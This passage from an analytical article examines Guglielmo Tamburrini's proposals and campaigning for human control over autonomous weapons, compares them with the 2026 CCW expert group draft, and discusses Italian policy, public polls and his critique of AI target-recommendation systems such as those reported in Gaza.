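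Amoroso and Tamburrini replied that the commander also has to know that the actual situation resembles the planned one in the relevant respects. This may be easy with a missile that flies for 30 seconds over open sea, but it is much harder with a weapon that spends hours over a city. Their reply is convincing, but it supports strict limits on time and place at least as well as it supports a general prohibition of L5.

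### Can anyone control a fast weapon?

Amoroso and Tamburrini admitted in a footnote that certain defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow, and suggested special rules for them. For example, a screen might colour incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. This could help a supervisor notice that something was wrong and switch the system off, but would hardly help them judge each interception. The supervisor of Iron Dome is therefore a weak fail-safe. The system is acceptable mainly because it shoots at rockets, and the human control required by L4 adds fairly little.

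Even defensive systems can kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. Amoroso and Tamburrini cited these accidents as a tragic example of automation bias. The accidents also show why an exception for defence against objects needs a condition about where the system operates, since friendly aircraft may be flying there.

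Amoroso and Tamburrini thought L4 was too weak for weapons used to attack. They argued in 2021 that the weapons would get faster until supervision was an illusion, and that automation bias is worse when a person can only veto what the machine has already decided. Requiring approval before each attack (L3) is better but does not solve the problem, because the levels specify who decides and in what order, but not how long the person must have or how many targets one person may handle. An army could formally satisfy L3 with an officer who had only seconds to approve each strike. The requirements for training and design would help somewhat, but they contain no numbers either.

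The rules were meant partly to slow weapons down to human speed. The 2019 paper ends by noting that tying the pace of attacks to human reaction times would reduce the danger of war accelerating beyond anyone's control. This connects the rules to Tamburrini's older worries about global security. The slower pace also gives governments a reason to reject the rules, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

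### The 2026 draft compared

On 4 September 2026, the expert group adopted its own set of elements for a possible agreement. The Netherlands led the drafting as chair from 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A chair, however, has to write for the whole group, not its own government.

The December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which fits Amoroso and Tamburrini's view that different weapons need different controls. The draft's limits on targets, area and time resemble the "what" and "where" conditions of their 2019 rules. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed a paragraph stating that states cannot transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, which was also the concern behind the accountability argument.

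None of this is good evidence that the 2019 paper influenced the draft. The British organisation Article 36 had promoted meaningful human control since 2013, and American delegates argued in 2018 that the right level of human judgement depends on the context.

The draft also differs greatly from Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal. It has no five levels and no default of L1 or L2. Under the December version, states must not make or acquire weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but Human Rights Watch complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the text did not clearly prohibit weapons that lack human control. A Brimstone searching a kill box could probably be legal under such a text if the box was small enough and a commander was responsible for it. In this respect the draft is closer to the Dutch view of 2015.

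The two texts also define their subject differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted to apply human control to all weapons, to avoid long arguments over the definition of an autonomous weapon. The expert group defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari points out that the components of a military network may combine differently from one attack to the next, with different sensors finding the target, so it isn't always possible to say in advance what belongs to the weapon system. This would also be a problem for the if-then rules, because Amoroso and Tamburrini wanted states to write exceptions for specific types and models of weapon.

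In January, Human Rights Watch objected that the drafters had deleted the requirement for weapons to be understandable, which called for their effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". Similar provisions were back by 1 September, when Human Rights Watch urged states to keep them. But American and Russian diplomats then removed wording about predictability and reliability in the last 15 hours of the talks, according to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, a summary of a Washington Post report that relied on anonymous sources. The negotiators also cut provisions on ethical considerations and a requirement for a person to review targets selected by AI before an attack. That review requirement would have been close to L3, so cutting it took the text further from what Amoroso and Tamburrini had proposed.

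Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Turkey, by contrast, joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, according to a United Nations transcript.

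## What has he campaigned for in Italy, and what does he argue there now?

In Italy, Tamburrini has tried to persuade politicians, other researchers, students and the general public that the country should support binding limits on autonomous weapons. At first he asked for a ban. In his recent writing, he accepts a mix of prohibitions and regulations, and he pays as much attention to software that only recommends targets as to autonomous weapons.

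### A seminar for members of parliament

On 5 July 2018 he spoke at a seminar in a parliamentary building in Rome, which USPID and the Italian disarmament network organised with Archivio Disarmo. The programme, *Killer robots* (2018), lists him on a panel on law, rights, economics, ethics and warfare with Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the economist Raul Caruso. Francesco Vignarca of the Italian network was then to discuss Italy's position with politicians. The organisers listed Luca Frusone of the Five Star Movement and Erasmo Palazzotto of the left-wing Free and Equal party, both members of the defence committee, and had also invited Lia Quartapelle of the Democratic Party. Tamburrini does not seem to have published his talk.

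The organisers wanted Parliament to reconsider the issue. In December 2017 a deputy, Stefano Quintarelli, had proposed a motion for a ban on autonomous weapons. Parliament rejected it and passed vaguer texts with roughly the same aim. The government opposed a ban more clearly, arguing that a total ban or other general limits "would be premature" and that existing humanitarian law was enough to judge each system case by case. By then 26 countries had called for a ban.

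### The 2019 appeal

In early 2019, Tamburrini promoted an appeal in which Italian researchers in AI, robotics, computing and related fields called for a ban. The other promoters were Amoroso, Vignarca and Diego Latella, a computer scientist who was USPID's national secretary at the time of the Rome seminar.

*Appello dei ricercatori di intelligenza artificiale, robotica e informatica e discipline collegate* (2019) makes four objections to autonomous weapons. Two are common ones, about whether the weapons can comply with humanitarian law and who is responsible for war crimes. The other two are that the weapons let machines decide whether a person lives or dies, and that victims cannot appeal to the humanity they share with their enemies.

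The last two objections are versions of the argument from dignity. They apply to weapons that attack people but have little force against one that shoots down rockets. The researchers nevertheless wanted to ban the whole class of weapons that lack meaningful human control. They did not explain whether a supervisor who can switch the weapon off has such control. Amoroso and Tamburrini answered this question five months later, when their working paper for the UN talks allowed supervised defensive systems such as Iron Dome.

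The researchers also argued briefly that autonomous weapons threaten international stability, because they could make conflicts too fast for anyone to understand or control. They did not mention nuclear weapons, which had been central to Tamburrini's case in Geneva.

They welcomed Italy's plans to invest in AI and did not oppose all military uses of it, listing national defence among the fields it could improve. This probably made it easier for people who work on AI to sign.

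The researchers asked the government and Parliament to take a firm stand against autonomous weapons, starting at the CCW meeting in Geneva on 25–29 March 2019, and to join the countries that wanted a binding treaty to ban them. The published text includes an address for people who want to sign but not the number of signatories. Neither the government nor Parliament seems to have replied formally.

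### Italian policy and public opinion

Italy later moved closer to the campaign, though not as far as the researchers had asked. It voted for the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons. By 2024 Italy, France and Germany supported a two-tier approach that would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest. This was a real change for Italy, which had earlier called general limits premature. But using a weapon that cannot comply with the law is already illegal, so the prohibition adds less than it might seem to.

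Campaigners have continued to press Parliament on autonomous weapons. On 15 January 2026 the Italian network and Archivio Disarmo held a public meeting in the Senate on how to regulate them (Archivio Disarmo, *Killer robots, oggi al Senato l'incontro per fermare le armi autonome letali*, 2026). Senator Tino Magni hosted the meeting.

Archivio Disarmo also polled Italians in 2019 and 2025. For the first poll, reported in *L'opinione pubblica italiana e le armi autonome* (2019), a polling company interviewed 1,000 adults in February 2019, half by telephone and half online. Their answers varied widely by age and political party. In the 2025 poll, 74 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons. Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Intelligenza artificiale vs intelligenza popolare*, described the public's views as a mixture of intuitions and fears.

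In the 2019 poll, interviewers told people that some countries were developing weapons able to operate alone on the battlefield, and asked whether they were for or against such weapons. The question was too general to distinguish between kinds of weapon. Someone who opposes a robot that hunts people may well approve of Iron Dome. Archivio Disarmo also ran the 2019 poll as part of the Stop Killer Robots campaign. Neither poll measures Tamburrini's influence.

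### What he told the public in Naples and Rome

On 13 April 2021 the University of Naples Federico II held a conference on science and peace in memory of Pietro Greco, a science journalist who had died the previous December. IRIAD Review, Archivio Disarmo's monthly journal, published the proceedings as *Scienza e Pace* (2022). In the introduction, Tamburrini and the sociologist Ilenia Picardi took up Greco's idea that science is, and should be, a bridge for peace, because scientists form a community with shared values across borders. Greco found this idea in an appeal for peace that Albert Einstein and the physiologist Georg Friedrich Nicolai made to Europeans at the start of the First World War. Amoroso's paper put the AI and robotics researchers who worry about autonomous weapons in the same tradition as the physicists, chemists and biologists who worked to control earlier weapons.

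Shared values have not always kept scientists from helping to build weapons. In 1939 Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, which helped to start the American programme. Fabrizio Battistelli, a sociologist and president of Archivio Disarmo, recalled this while chairing a round table at the Sapienza University of Rome on 6 December 2023. The speakers included Tamburrini and Giorgio Parisi, a winner of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. According to Archivio Disarmo's *Le guerre in mano alle macchine, il Premio Nobel Parisi* (2023), physics and sociology students packed the theatre. Parisi told them that society has to control the power of AI, much as it has regulated printing.

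The transcript of Tamburrini's talk, in IRIAD Review's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2024), covers the familiar objections to autonomous weapons and then the danger of machines that act or advise too fast for people to keep up. He compared interactions between autonomous weapons to the flash crash on Wall Street, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and share prices suddenly fell. Prices recovered the same day, but the deaths in a war that started this way would be permanent.

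He also criticised a 2021 proposal by the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to use AI in early-warning systems for nuclear attack. The commission argued that AI would process data from satellites and other sensors faster, leaving people more time to decide how to respond. Tamburrini replied that AI makes probabilistic predictions, so it would occasionally be wrong, with catastrophic consequences. He added that leaders would want to know why the system had raised the alarm. Since the most successful systems cannot provide an explanation, the leaders might lose the time they had gained.

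His example was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who received a computer warning that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov had minutes to decide and correctly judged it a false alarm. Tamburrini wondered whether an officer today would dare to contradict a system that had analysed more data than a person could in several lifetimes. This is a serious worry, but a better system might not have raised the false alarm. AI makes people less likely to act on a false alarm only if it reduces the number of false alarms by more than it increases people's trust in those that remain.

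Tamburrini concluded that computer scientists should now take responsibility, as physicists, chemists and biologists had done. He wanted them to warn the public, politicians and diplomats about the risks and to help build trust between countries. He did not ask them to stop their research, which he thought would have many valuable uses.

### The Red Cross plan and the AI-flown fighter

In the same talk, Tamburrini called the ICRC's plan a very reasonable basis for a treaty. He explained the plan in more detail in his chapter of the 2025 report on military AI by Battistelli and colleagues.

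The ICRC published the plan in 2021. Its first tier would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, understand and explain, and any that attack people directly. The second tier would restrict the rest to attacking military objects and limit how long, where and on what scale they operate, so that a person could supervise each attack. The supervisor would have to be able to correct the weapon or switch it off in time. Tamburrini thinks Iron Dome seems to meet these conditions, since its operators choose the area it protects and can disable it.

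He has softened towards the plan. In the chapter, Tamburrini does not repeat his and Amoroso's criticism that the plan lacks a restrictive default, and he observes that two-tier proposals have much wider support among governments than a total ban ever had. It may be sensible to accept a weaker treaty that more countries would sign. But he doubts that new weapons will fit even these rules.

His main example is a 2023 US Air Force experiment in which an AI system flew a fighter jet in a dogfight against another fighter. Pilots on board could take over but never needed to. The AI only flew the aircraft, but the jet would become an autonomous weapon if engineers also let the AI select and attack targets.

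Tamburrini doubts that anyone could supervise such a weapon properly. A dogfight is fast and hard to predict, especially if many aircraft take part. The jet would have no pilot on board, and signals from a ground station thousands of kilometres away would arrive too late to correct a rapid manoeuvre. A controller in a nearby aircraft could respond faster, but the enemy could jam the signals or shoot that aircraft down. Commanders would then have to abandon the mission or let the jet continue alone, and Tamburrini fears they might cite military necessity to justify the second choice. He worries even more about jets that also bomb targets on the ground.

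This does not show that the plan is flawed. If nobody can intervene in time, the rules would forbid using the jet in that way, as intended. But a government with a very effective autonomous fighter would be reluctant to give it up. Tamburrini notes that the ICRC repeated its proposal almost word for word in 2024, after the experiment, and argues that the continuing lack of a treaty makes the problem worse.

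The example also raises a question about dignity that he does not discuss. An enemy fighter aircraft is a military object, so the ban on attacking people would presumably not protect it, even with a pilot inside. The pilot could therefore die because of a machine's decision without the ban being breached.

### When a person approves every target

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject. It does not attack anything itself, so a treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it. Tamburrini argues that human control can still become a formality if the person has no real chance to evaluate the proposals.

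He relies on reporting about Gaza by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. They reported that after Hamas's massacre of 7 October 2023, the Israeli army used systems called Habsora, Lavender and Where's Daddy? to list potential targets. Automation had increased the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. A member of the targeting division compared the work to a factory. Staff went quickly through a checklist, had no time to examine a target in depth, and felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. According to the same reporting, tests had found that up to 10 per cent of identifications were wrong.

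The Israeli army disputed this account in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and check that an attack would be lawful.

Tamburrini's explanation is that the software produces targets faster than people can carefully check them, and the reviewers then face pressure to hurry from commanders who want to act before the enemy does. One person working an eight-hour day would have less than five minutes for each of 100 targets. Spending two hours on each in the same day would take 25 people.

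He then uses Daniel Kahneman's psychology to explain why hurried reviewers tend to agree with the machine. Kahneman distinguished fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, and people short of time often accept their intuitive answer. They also focus on the information in front of them and neglect what is missing. For example, a reviewer may see that a man's phone was in contact with a militant's and not ask whether someone else was using it. The software's suggestion can also act as an anchor, an initial piece of information that people rely on too heavily even if it is wrong. Exaggerated claims about AI and respect for superiors make it even harder to object.

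Reviewers also have to look for mistakes that the software has learned from people. In *Caratteristiche, prospettive e problematicità dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, Latella, Siroli and Tamburrini (2023) mentioned a British medical school whose selection software rejected qualified women and members of minorities because it had learned from a biased committee's decisions. Targeting software that learned from analysts' past decisions could also repeat their errors, and a reviewer who shared the analysts' assumptions might not notice.

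The use of the Gaza reports is open to criticism. In *L'IA nell'azione bellica*, Tamburrini (2024) explicitly based his conclusions on the assumption that there was some truth in the testimony. The 2025 chapter is less careful and treats the 10 per cent error rate as demonstrated by tests. It also combines figures for different systems. The increase in targets concerns Habsora, which mainly proposes buildings, while the error rate concerns Lavender, which lists people. The error rate also does not show that the software made targeting less accurate, because there is no figure for how often analysts were wrong without it.

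The psychological argument is stronger than this example. Even if a system made only one mistake in 100 suggestions, a reviewer would still have to catch it, and might be less inclined to question a suggestion after seeing 99 good ones.

### How could armies keep the control real?

Tamburrini says early in the chapter that he will consider countermeasures, but he mostly gives general conditions. Reviewers need enough time and must be free from undue pressure. In the 2024 article, he added that they need enough expertise and the ability to resist automation bias, and that they will have to cope with software whose reasoning they cannot inspect. He made commanders responsible for doing what they can to secure these conditions, which is important because a reviewer can hardly slow down if a superior officer is counting the targets.

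These conditions are reasonable but would be difficult to enforce, since any army can claim that its reviewers have enough time. An army could adopt more specific measures, such as limiting how many targets each reviewer handles in a shift and rewarding reviewers for catching mistakes. It could also add known false targets to the list and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

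Measures like these would slow an army down, so a government is unlikely to adopt them unilaterally. Tamburrini calls for stronger diplomatic and intergovernmental action on military AI in general, and points to General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which addressed applications of AI beyond autonomous weapons.
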